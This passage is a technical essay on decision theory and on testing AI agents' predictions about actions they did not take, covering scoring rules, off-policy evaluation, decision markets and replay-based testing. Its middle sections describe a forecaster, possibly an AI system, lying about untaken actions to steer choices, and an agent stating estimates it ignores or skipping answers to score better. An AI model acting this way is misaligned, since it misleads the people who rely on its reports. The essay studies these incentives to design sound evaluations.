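where $C(A \mid B)$ means "if $B$ were the case, $A$ would be the case". If an agent believes that a rollback would work and then rolls back, the rollback has to work, or the belief was false. The agent can therefore test any counterfactual about an action by taking the action. It doesn't have to explore at random. It experiments when it thinks the information is worth the cost, and it can leave a button that might destroy the world alone.

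This theory handles the bridge problem easily, because a proof that crossing leads to −10 doesn't force the agent to believe that crossing *would* lead to −10. But Demski thinks the minimal rule permits too much. He argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, mainly by using a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

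*Dutch-Booking CDT* gives an example based on a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and is waiting in the place he predicted. An agent that follows causal decision theory is equally likely to do either, and while choosing, it thinks each option gives it a 50% chance of survival. A bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values this at $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$ and accepts. Once it has acted, it treats its action as evidence of where Death is, and is sure that it will die. The bookmaker now offers to pay the agent 0.5 if it agrees to pay 3 should it survive, and the agent accepts that too.

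| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bet made while choosing | −1 | +2 |
| Bet made after acting | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent may foresee this and still take the first bet, because the bookmaker will offer the second one either way. Demski assumes that the agent can't stop itself from accepting the second. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents related cases, including one in which a single choice made on causal principles loses money on average.

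It is unclear how much such a loss should count against an agent's beliefs. Demski wasn't sure how special a status to give Dutch books. The original Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, supports the ordinary rules of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, there has been considerable debate about whether anyone can state even that argument convincingly.

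The argument is also weakest for the actions that matter most here, those the agent is unlikely to take. The expected loss is proportional to the probability that the agent takes the action, so the argument has no force for an action the agent is certain not to take, such as picking the $10 bill.

A commenter raised the case of the cosmic ray, where the bookmaker can exploit the agent's two views of the right-hand path only by getting the agent to go right. A bet large enough to do that makes going right the sensible choice, so going right is no longer a sign of damage. Demski answered that the bookmaker can use tiny bets. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker charges it a millionth of a unit for a contract that pays 2 units if a ray makes the agent go right. While the agent is deciding to go left, the bookmaker buys the contract back for a tenth of the price. The agent loses nine tenths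 of a millionth of a unit whatever happens.

Demski's reply works only if the agent thinks that deciding to go left rules out going right, and a careful agent needn't think that. If it remembers that a ray could still divert it, the contract is worth two millionths of a unit and it will refuse to sell.

### Equal but separate

Demski's solution is to require the two kinds of expectation to agree in real situations, without calculating one from the other. At the bridge, suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation and its conditional expectation for crossing both start at 10. They agree, so no bookmaker can exploit a difference. Now try to run the proof about the bridge:

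1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10.
3. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectations, so it may still cross because crossing looks better.
4. That isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.

A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem does not apply. No such proof appears, so the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations differ only under the false supposition that such a proof exists.

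It is much harder to explain why they should agree everywhere else. The minimal rule isn't enough, as Demski shows with a small Newcomb's problem in which the sure box holds $1 and the other holds either $10 or nothing. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor whose traders bet directly on counterfactuals. It takes one box and gets $10. A trader who thinks the contents are already fixed concludes that taking both would have paid $11. A rival thinks that the perfect predictor would have foreseen this, so that taking both would have paid $1. The minimal rule says only that the prediction for one box must be $10. If most of the market agrees with the first trader, the price for two boxes can stay around $11 forever, and the rival probably loses money. (A commenter disputed that last step, and Demski left the question open.)

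Refunding bets on actions the agent doesn't take would help the rival. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box, the first trader's view makes one box worth $5 and two boxes worth $6. Taking one box actually yields $10 and taking two yields $1, so that view is wrong about whichever action the agent takes. But refunds also protected the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem, and Demski thinks a design based on them would probably still need the chicken rule. The bets would also have to ignore proofs about what an action leads to until the agent takes it, which he admits "sounds like a huge hack".

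One commenter argued that separating the two kinds of reasoning only moves the problem into a new system. Suppose the agent works out its counterfactuals in a separate logical system, X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X follows the usual rules of inference and can describe the agent's program, the same proof works inside X. Demski replied that he wants X to have so few rules that the proof fails. He conceded that this makes crossing permissible but doesn't show that an agent who stays off the bridge is irrational. He also had no proposal for ruling the bad proof out, so an agent with unlucky starting beliefs could still be misled by it. He had listed requirements for an agent but hadn't built one that meets them.

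### What is left of accuracy

Even if counterfactuals are subjective, an agent can be wrong about them, because its prediction for the action it takes has to match the result. Demski also expects a patient agent to test any lasting disagreement between its counterfactual and conditional expectations, because the answer could be valuable. If the agent gets good feedback and does not fear irreversible harm, its predictions should then approach the results it observes. If it considers an action too dangerous to try, its counterfactual and conditional expectations for that action may differ forever, and the theory gives no grounds for calling either one a mistake.

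Elstein and Williams judge counterfactual suppositions by a stricter standard, the chance of the outcome conditional on the action. This standard applies whether or not the agent ever takes that action. The minimal rule lets an agent that never takes the $10 bill keep believing that taking it would pay nothing, but that belief is wrong by the chance standard.

A more radical view is that counterfactuals don't exist in the world, which contains only what the agent does. People have to construct the alternatives, much as they have to decide whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced. Different constructions may suit different questions, and none is uniquely correct. Demski and Garrabrant answer that calling counterfactuals an invention of the agent doesn't remove the puzzle, since intelligent agents do *something* that lets them choose well, and nobody has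 explained what it is.

A tester can accept that there are several definitions and still mark predictions as right or wrong, as long as she says which one she is using. In the five-and-ten problem, the choice of definition makes little difference, because overriding the agent's output to take the $10 and installing a program that always takes it both yield $10. The choice matters a great deal in the Troll Bridge problem. If she forces the agent across and the troll treats that like random exploration, the bridge blows up and the agent's prediction of −10 looks accurate. If she installs an agent that crosses because it expects to arrive safely, that agent gets 10.

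## How can a prediction be scored when its action was not taken?

If a tester has an agent roll back a failed service, she sees what the rollback does but not what a restart would have done to the same fault. Nobody can observe the effects of two alternative actions on the same case, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Each decision therefore gives the tester only one outcome to compare with the agent's predictions, so she needs another source of evidence to score its predictions about the actions not taken.

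Holland describes two ways around the problem, both resting on assumptions that are usually untestable. The "scientific" solution assumes that cases are alike. Someone who flicks a light switch believes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. That belief is much weaker if the light has been going on and off by itself. Engineers can sometimes make the cases more alike by restoring a program's saved state and trying the other action. The "statistical" solution compares the average outcome of cases that got one action with the average outcome of cases that got another. This can show how the actions differ on average, though not in a single case. That is enough to score a prediction made before the choice, because the quantity being predicted is a probability.

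### Scoring a probability against a yes or no

Even when the agent does roll back, the result is a success or a failure and never "0.7". The *quadratic score*, also known as the Brier score, deals with this by squaring the difference between the prediction $f$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Low scores are good. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

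$$E\left[(f-y)^2\right] = (p-f)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a rollback has a 0.7 chance of working, the server agent's prediction of 0.1 has an expected squared error of $0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57$, compared with 0.21 for an accurate prediction of 0.7.

The quadratic score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real credence. Many natural formulas lack this property. For example, if the score were the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, a forecaster that gave success a probability of 0.7 would expect an error of 0.42 if it reported 0.7, but only 0.3 if it reported 1.

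A single outcome is weak evidence of which prediction is more accurate. If a rollback succeeds 70% of the time, a predicted probability of 0.7 is correct, but a prediction of 0.1 scores better whenever the rollback fails. Over ten rollbacks, the chance that the 0.1 prediction scores better overall is about 1%.

The term $p(1-p)$ is the part of the error that no forecaster can avoid. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and close to zero for an action that almost never works, so even an honest, perfectly informed forecaster gets different scores for different actions. This matters when the forecaster can influence which action the tester sees.

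### Using records of past choices

If an agent always restarts and never rolls back, its log contains no rollback outcomes to compare with its predictions. If it picks its actions partly at random, the log will eventually include outcomes for every action. But averaging the outcomes for each action can still mislead, because the agent may choose an action more often in the cases where that action works best.

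Suppose half of all faults are minor and half are serious, and rollbacks fix 90% of the minor ones and 50% of the serious ones, which averages 0.7. The agent rolls back with probability 0.4 when a fault is minor and 0.1 when it is serious. The log of 1,000 faults would typically look like this:

| Fault | Cases | Rollbacks | Successes | Weight | Successes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 500 | 200 | 180 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 450 |
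| Serious | 500 | 50 | 25 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 250 |

In the log, 205 of 250 rollbacks succeeded, a rate of 0.82. This rate is too high because most of the rollbacks were on minor faults. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects it by dividing each result by the probability that the agent would take that action in that case. Each rollback on a serious fault then counts as ten, and the estimated success rate is $700/1{,}000 = 0.7$. The same weights also correct squared errors. The agent's prediction of 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.67 over the recorded rollbacks, and weighting lowers it to 0.57.

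Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced this kind of weighting for sample surveys in 1952. Researchers later applied it to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of one policy's choices to estimate how well a different policy would do. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) warns that weighted estimates often vary a lot, especially when the two policies differ greatly. For a prediction of 0.1 about rollbacks that work 70% of the time, the noise in a log of 1,000 cases depends heavily on how often the agent rolls back:

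| Probability of a rollback | Expected number of rollbacks | Weight | Estimated squared error, with typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 | 0.57 ± 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.57 ± 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.68 |

In the last row, the log has a 37% chance of containing no rollbacks. The weighted estimate is then zero, which looks like perfect accuracy. Dividing by the actual number of rollbacks instead of the expected number reduces the noise (to about 0.12 in the third row), but it can't make up for missing trials.

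*Doubly robust* estimation adds a statistical model that predicts the result in every case, then uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(x_i) + \frac{1[a_i = \text{roll back}]}{\pi(x_i)}\,\bigl(y_i - m(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $m(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for a fault of type $x_i$, and $\pi(x_i)$ is the probability of a rollback for that type. The fraction is zero whenever the agent did something else.

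Suppose the model wrongly predicts a success rate of 0.8 for rollbacks on both kinds of fault. The log has 20 more successes than the model predicts for minor faults and 15 fewer for serious ones. Weighting turns these differences into +50 and −150, so the correction is $-100/1{,}000 = -0.1$ and the estimate is 0.7. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, successes match the model's predictions for both kinds of fault, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.7. The method is unbiased if either the model or the weights are accurate, but it fails when both are wrong. With the model at 0.8 and a weight of 4 for every rollback, the estimate is 0.82, no better than the raw log. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces the method back to statistical work on incomplete data in the 1970s.

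### When the records can't help

None of these methods can score a prediction about an action that never appears in the log. If the agent never rolls back on serious faults, its log is consistent with rollbacks fixing none of them or all of them. Since serious faults are half of the total, the overall success rate of rollbacks could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range. A model that treats serious faults like minor ones can give an estimate, but the log has no data to test that assumption.

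Records also mislead when an unrecorded factor affected both the choice and the result. The agent that unknowingly responded to small delays rolled back mostly when the backup server was up, so 95% of its rollbacks worked, although a rollback's overall chance of working was 70%. If the log doesn't mention the delays, a tester can see only that the agent rolls back 66% of the time, so she gives every rollback the same weight and her estimate stays at 95%. Even a large log of deliberate choices doesn't prevent this error, but choosing at random does, because a random number has no connection with the state of the server.

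Old records can also go out of date, as when engineers fix a bug overnight.

### How a forecaster can gain by steering the choice

So far the forecaster has had no influence on which predictions the tester checks. But in practice, people ask for predictions to act on them. Suppose a manager must choose between action X, which works 60% of the time, and action Y, which works 5% of the time. She takes whichever action the forecaster rates higher and scores only the prediction for that action.

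An honest forecaster gives X a 0.6 chance of success and Y a 0.05 chance. The manager takes X, and the forecaster's expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the forecaster instead calls X hopeless and gives Y its true 0.05, the manager chooses Y, and the expected squared error is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The lie about X cuts the expected error by four fifths and is never checked, because X is not taken. It also lowers the manager's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.05. The forecaster has this incentive even without a bias against X, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

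Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an everyday version in which traffic on one road is hard to forecast. A forecaster who falsely announces a terrible jam there sends drivers to a road where traffic is easier to forecast, and the false announcement is never tested. They also prove that if a forecast can influence the choice at all, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts, even about the action people take.

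A machine-learning system's incentive to steer choices through its predictions depends on how its developers use the score. If they fit the system to records of past choices, its predictions can't change which actions were taken, so accurate predictions fit best. The incentive to steer appears when they reward the system for how well its predictions score after those predictions have been used to choose the action. Boeken and colleagues separate these two objectives mathematically. Their result for fitting covers only the actions that occur in the records, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for other actions.

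Decision markets have a related problem. In these markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each available action, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and bets on the other actions are cancelled. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

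The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If this trader honestly lowers solar to 1/3, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. In this case, the trader has an incentive to steer the company away from the better action and towards the one that other traders have misjudged.

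### Checking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that to make honesty the uniquely best report in such a market, the decision maker must give every action some probability of being chosen. Imagine two forecasters who disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take. Any report they could make has the same expected score for both of them, so the same reports are best for both. Those reports can't match two different beliefs, and at least one forecaster therefore has no positive reason to be honest. (With a single forecaster there are technical exceptions, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to matter in practice.)

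Random choice alone isn't enough. The decision maker also has to divide each score by the probability of the action, as with the log. Suppose the manager takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time:

| Forecasts for X and Y | Usual choice | Expected squared error | Expected weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.05 | X | 0.238 | 0.2875 |
| 0 and 0.05 | Y | 0.053 | 0.6475 |

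Lying is still very advantageous without the weights. The weights make each action count equally, however rarely the manager takes it, and the lie then more than doubles the expected error. Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

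The manager can make the probability of the worse action as small as she likes. At 1%, she loses about one success in every 180 decisions. But the scores vary more as the probability shrinks. If she takes Y at 1% and it works, the weighted error is about 90. She also has to follow the random draw, even when it picks the worse action. Once she has the forecasts, she has a strong reason to skip the draw, and a forecaster who expects her to skip it will lie again. If the worse action were deleting a live database, taking it because of a random draw would be indefensible.

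The 2022 paper *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* applies the weighted scores to learning programs that advise a decision maker, and sets the score to zero for any action with no chance of being chosen. Boeken and colleagues warn that the weights are exact only if the scorer knows the probabilities, and that it is unclear whether she can estimate the weights without bias when she doesn't.

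### Settling for less than a full set of predictions

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a decision maker who always takes the recommended action can give an expert a positive reason to be honest about which action is best and about that action's expected value, but about nothing else concerning its results. Any extra reward for predicting the details would make predictable actions more attractive to recommend. In their example, the best action leads to one of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An expert rewarded by the quadratic score for predicting the outcome recommends the bad action, because it can forecast the result perfectly.

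Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share in the server project pays $100 if the service revives and nothing otherwise, and the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on. If the expert recommends a restart, which has a 0.8 chance of success, it keeps buying until the price reaches $80 and expects a profit of $3,160. If it recommends a rollback, which has a 0.7 chance, it expects only $2,415. The expert therefore recommends the restart, and the number of shares it buys shows what it thinks a restart is worth.

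The manager learns almost nothing about the alternatives from the payment. An expert that gives a rollback a 0.1 chance of working and one that gives it a 0.7 chance both recommend a restart and buy the same shares. Even for the restart, she can infer a probability from the shares only because there are two possible outcomes. If the service could come back with either yesterday's settings or today's, and she valued both equally, she couldn't tell from the shares which to expect.

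Boeken and colleagues show that she can learn more about the chosen action if she knows that any two actions differ in value by at least some minimum amount. She can then add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. They also propose removing the unavoidable part of the error, so that an easy action no longer scores better than a hard one. If an action succeeds in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ trials, the corrected score for a prediction $f$ is

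$$(\hat{p}-f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

After seven successes in ten rollbacks, a prediction of 0.1 scores 0.337 and a prediction of 0.7 scores −0.023. An accurate prediction scores zero on average for any action, so the forecaster has no incentive to steer the manager to Y. However, this scoring doesn't penalize the forecaster for lying about an action she never takes.

Competition between forecasters also reduces steering. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters play a zero-sum game, so one gains only what others lose, and the decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast she receives for each action. If one forecaster falsely calls action X hopeless and a rival gives it a 0.6 chance of success, she takes X and the liar loses to the rival. In any equilibrium she takes the best action. The paper guarantees only that forecasters gain nothing by lying about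 untaken actions.

All these schemes assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have their own stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, it compensates experts for what they lose when the decision maker takes an action they like less, but it assumes that the action doesn't affect the event being forecast. The method therefore doesn't apply to most predictions of what an agent's own actions would lead to.

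No later work has removed the basic difficulty. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with prediction-market methods as a hard problem. It discusses a recent market design for settling bets on outcomes nobody can verify, which might include the outcomes of untaken actions, but concludes that such markets are truthful only if all traders start from the same prior beliefs.

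### Why predictions about chosen actions run high

An agent's estimates can be *unbiased*, with errors that average out to zero, and still look overconfident for the actions it chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The optimizer's curse*. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it happens to be too high. On average, the chosen option therefore turns out worse than estimated.

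In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The effect fades as the options move apart. Smith and Winkler published corrected figures in 2007, after a reader noticed that the original paper had made it fade too quickly:

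| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose three repairs each work 60% of the time. An agent tries each one ten times on a test system, predicts that it will work as often as it did there, and chooses the repair with the highest prediction. Its predictions average 0.60 over all three repairs, which is the true rate, but they average about 0.73 for the repair it chooses and about 0.54 for the two it rejects.

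A tester who checked only the chosen repairs would find that they worked 60% of the time, though the agent had predicted 73%. She would conclude that the agent is poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the repairs work, and she would be right about the chosen repairs. But if she lowered all its predictions by 13 percentage points, its predictions for the rejected repairs, which were already too low, would become less accurate.

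Accuracy on chosen actions can also overstate accuracy across all the options. The server agent's prediction of 0.8 for restarts was perfect, but its prediction for rollbacks was off by 0.6. So accuracy on chosen actions isn't even a rough estimate of overall accuracy, unless the tester has a separate reason to think the errors are similar for chosen and unchosen actions. She can get a fair sample by choosing which predictions to check without regard to how highly the agent rates each action.

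Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the agent combines each estimate with what it already knew about options of that kind. If earlier experience suggests that repairs work about 60% of the time, and the agent gives this experience as much weight as 20 trials, then eight successes in ten new trials lead to a prediction of $(12+8)/(20+10) = 0.67$ instead of 0.8. In the example, this lowers the average prediction for the chosen repair from 0.73 to 0.64. The average is still too high because the agent allows for differences between repairs that don't exist here. If its prior beliefs matched how repairs actually vary, its predictions would be right on average whichever repair it chose, because they would already take account of everything it used to choose.

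Another remedy is to choose with one part of the data and predict with the rest. The agent could use five trials of each repair to pick one, then base its prediction on the other five, which had no influence on the choice. *Cross-fitting* does this and then swaps the two halves, so that all the data is used for both steps. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulations, including some based on data from an online testing platform. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar. When they differed a lot, leaving the winner's estimate uncorrected did best, as one would expect from how Smith and Winkler's figures shrink. These corrections improve the estimate for the winner, which the server agent already had right, so they wouldn't have exposed its mistake about rollbacks.

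## How can a test separate predictions from choices?

A tester should check an agent's forecasts about harmful actions, such as deleting a database, on a copy of the system. There she can make the agent take any action, including ones it would never choose, without losing anyone's data. A *forced action* is one that the tester imposes in place of the agent's own choice. In a *replay*, the tester restores the state in which the agent made a decision and runs the environment again from there. By combining the two, she can check the agent's prediction and its choice against the same evidence and score them separately.

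### The test step by step

For the failed service, the test could run like this:

1. **Save the state.** The tester copies the servers, along with everything the agent has read and written so far.
2. **Ask for predictions.** She starts a copy of the agent and asks how likely the service is to be running an hour later if she makes the agent restart it, roll it back or rebuild it. The agent answers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5.
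3. **Record the free choice.** She starts a fresh copy, asks it nothing and lets it act. Language models pick their words partly at random, so she repeats this and notes how often the agent takes each action.
4. **Force each action.** She restores the saved state, makes the agent restart the service and records whether it revives. She does the same for a rollback and a rebuild, many times each.
5. **Score the predictions.** She compares each probability with the results, using a proper scoring rule. The agent's choice plays no part in this score.
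6. **Judge the choice.** She checks whether the agent took the action that its own predictions favoured, and how much value it lost compared with the best action.

To judge the choice, a tester also needs to know the agent's goals. If the agent's instructions assign 100 points to reviving a service and subtract 20 for a restart, the tester can calculate which action should score highest according to the agent's predictions. But if the agent also gives weight to keeping today's settings, she may mistake a sound choice for an error.

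Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use saved states and forced actions to train an agent that answers questions by searching and reading. From a saved state, they run the action the agent chose and, separately, one alternative, and let the same frozen version of the agent finish both runs. The difference between the final scores is one noisy measurement of how much better or worse the chosen action was than the alternative.

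Replaying a single state many times can give a misleading frequency. Suppose again that a rollback works only when a backup server is up, which the agent can't see. If the server happens to be up in the saved state, every forced rollback works, and a good prediction of a 0.7 chance of success looks too low. The tester therefore needs many saved failures that look alike to the agent. She learns more from forcing one rollback in each of 1,000 such failures than from forcing 1,000 rollbacks in the same one.

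She also needs enough trials to tell the actions apart. With a 20-point penalty for restarting, a rollback is worth 70 points and a restart 60. If she tries each action 100 times on separate failures, her estimate of the 10-point gap has a typical error of about 6 points. With 1,000 trials each, the error falls to about 2 points.

### What the tester has to fix in advance

The result depends on which alternatives the tester allows. If she leaves out the rollback, a restart is the best action on her list, and the agent that chose it has no regret. She should therefore write the list before she sees what the agent chooses. Meng and colleagues draw each alternative using only what came before the decision. They point out that a bad decision could look good if the alternative depended on the chosen action.

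She also has to decide who acts after the forced step. Suppose restarts carry no penalty, failures are independent and there is time for a second attempt. If a rollback fails, the agent restarts, so the overall chance of success is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$. If a restart fails, the agent rebuilds because it underrates rollbacks, so the overall chance is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$. A restart is therefore better when there is only one attempt, but a rollback is the better first step if this agent chooses the second.

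*Counterfactual Reasoning of Agents* suggests two ways to continue after a change. The tester can repeat the actions the agent originally took afterward, which tests whether the agent can predict the outcome, or let the agent repair its plan, which also tests its planning. Repeating the original actions can produce absurd results, such as the agent checking the log of a restart that never happened.

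Whether a prediction is right can also depend on its time horizon. A rollback may revive the service within an hour but leave it to crash overnight, so a prediction of success could be right for the first hour and wrong for the week. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents predict whether they will eventually complete the whole task. This avoids having to judge whether a single step is "correct", which is often unclear because long tasks can have many valid routes. But such a prediction also depends on how well the agent forecasts its own later behaviour.

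Finally, the tester has to say what she is changing. She could change the action, the user's request or a hidden fact about the environment. For example, an agent tests whether a substance conducts electricity, and someone asks what it would have observed if the battery had been dead. That question keeps the action the same, so it tests the agent's knowledge of circuits and not its predictions about untaken actions. (In Newcomb's problem, even "changing the action" is ambiguous, because overriding a program's output and replacing the program give different results.)

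A tester who forces an agent to act has to ask it about forced actions. For example, an agent might unknowingly respond to small delays when choosing whether to roll back, so that 95% of the rollbacks it chooses succeed but only 70% of forced ones do. If the tester asks "How likely is success if you choose to roll back?", the right answer is 0.95, but she would wrongly judge it too high if she compared it with the results of her forced trials.

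### Dividing regret in two

Once the tester knows the true value of each action, simple arithmetic can divide the agent's regret into two parts. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of the action it took, $V(a^*)$ the value of the best action, and $V(\hat{a})$ the value of the action that its own predictions rate highest. Then

$$V(a^*) - V(a) = \underbrace{[V(a^*) - V(\hat{a})]}_{\text{following its predictions}} + \underbrace{[V(\hat{a}) - V(a)]}_{\text{departing from them}}$$

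In the service example with a restart costing 20, the agent's predictions favour a restart, which is worth 60, while a rollback is worth 70 and a rebuild 50. The division depends on what the agent does:

| Action taken | Loss from following its predictions | Loss from departing from them | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rebuild | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Roll back | 10 | −10 | 0 |

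An agent that rebuilds loses 20. It would have lost 10 by following its predictions, and it loses another 10 by ignoring them. An agent that rolls back has no regret, because ignoring its wrong predictions saves the 10 it would have lost by following them. A tester who measured only regret would miss that this agent predicts wrongly and that it doesn't act on its predictions.

The division also works for an agent that doesn't always choose the same action. If it restarts 70% of the time and rebuilds 30% of the time, its average regret is 13, with 10 due to its predictions and 3 due to sometimes acting against them.

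As long as restarts are free, the part that comes from the predictions is zero, even though the agent's figure for rollbacks is wrong. The tester therefore still has to score each prediction separately.

She can also overestimate regret if she uses the same trials to find the best action and to measure its value. The highest success rate she observes is likely to be too high, just as an agent's highest estimate is, so even an agent that couldn't have done better will appear to have some regret. Using separate trials for the two steps, as in cross-fitting, avoids this.

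### Can the tester trust a stated probability?

Asking an agent about its options may change what it does. An agent that was about to restart the service may not have considered a rollback until the tester mentioned it, so she questions one copy of the agent and lets another choose. But the questioned copy may have thought harder than the one that acted, so its answers may not describe the beliefs behind the choice. To check, she can let some of the questioned copies act as well. If they restart the service 60% of the time and the unquestioned copies restart it 90% of the time, the questioning has changed the agent's behaviour.

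*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* has the agent write a confidence from 0 to 100 alongside each action. This method suits an agent that will always report its confidence when people use it. But the agent gives a confidence only for the course it is on, not for the actions it rejects.

The same design records a missing or garbled answer as 0.5, which could reward an agent for not answering in a test of untaken actions. A prediction of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, whatever the true chance of the outcome. The server agent's honest prediction of 0.1 for a rollback has an expected squared error of 0.57, so the agent would score better by giving no answer. A tester should count missing answers separately.

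An agent may also state an estimate that it doesn't use when choosing. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from 2025, warns that what a model says might not predict what it would do. If a predictor is imperfect and relies on what players say, a player does better by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes.

Checking whether the figures are consistent can expose some of these problems. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim and another copy for the probability that both that claim and a further one are true. The second probability can't be higher than the first if the two are consistent. A tester could similarly ask an agent how likely a rollback is to revive the service, and how likely the rollback is to revive the service with today's settings. If the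 second answer is higher, the agent can't be working from a single coherent set of probabilities. But even if its answers are consistent, the agent may not use them to choose what to do.

To test that, she can vary the cost of a restart. If the agent gives a figure of 0.1 for a rollback but switches to rollbacks once a restart costs more than 10, as an agent with a figure of 0.7 would, its words and actions don't match. This doesn't prove that it believes 0.7, since it might believe 0.1 and choose badly. Inferring a belief from behaviour requires assuming that the agent acts soundly on its beliefs, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

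### When a replay isn't faithful

A saved state has to include everything that affects the outcome, which for a running program means more than its files. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's entire working environment while it runs, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. Common tools for isolating agents don't copy all of this. Some save only the files, so anything a program held in memory is lost. The standard Unix method for duplicating a process copies only one of its threads, which can make a complex program crash or freeze.

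The agent's record of what happened has to match the restored environment. Otherwise, the record might include making a backup that doesn't exist in the restored system. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training runs, treats a saved point as ready only when it has captured the files and running programs and linked them to the text the model had seen by then.

The agent also mustn't learn what happened in the other runs. *Planarian* (2026) lets a game-playing agent return to an earlier point after its character dies, with information to guide its next attempt. This information helps the agent score higher, but in a test of predictions it would reveal the outcomes the agent is supposed to predict.

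Slow copying used to be a serious obstacle. Guo and colleagues cut the time to copy one chip-design environment from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds, mainly by having the copies share any memory that neither has changed. Trying three actions 1,000 times each requires 3,000 copies. Making them one after another would take about 72 hours at the old speed and about 52 minutes at the new one, not counting the time to run the actions.

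A tester can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or changing a record on another company's server. *Belayer*'s guarantee doesn't cover remote services that an agent can write to. A tester can replace such a service with an imitation, but then she learns only what the action does to the imitation.

Even a perfectly restored system may run differently each time, because tiny differences in timing can change which of two programs finishes first. This is fine if a tester wants to estimate the chance of success and the timing varies as much in her trials as in normal use, but it is a problem if she wants to know what would have happened on one particular occasion.

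A researcher can test the whole procedure by forcing the action that the agent would have taken anyway. If the service recovers 80% of the time when the agent chooses to restart it, but only 60% of the time when she forces the restart from the same states, something in the replay or the forcing has changed the outcome.

### Actions the agent would never take

A forced action can put an agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself. For example, if a test forces an agent to do a rollback it had just decided against, the agent's record will list the rollback as its own action. The agent may then undo the rollback, or infer that it had a good reason for it, as a language model does when it treats its own guess as evidence. The test result then partly reflects the agent's confusion.

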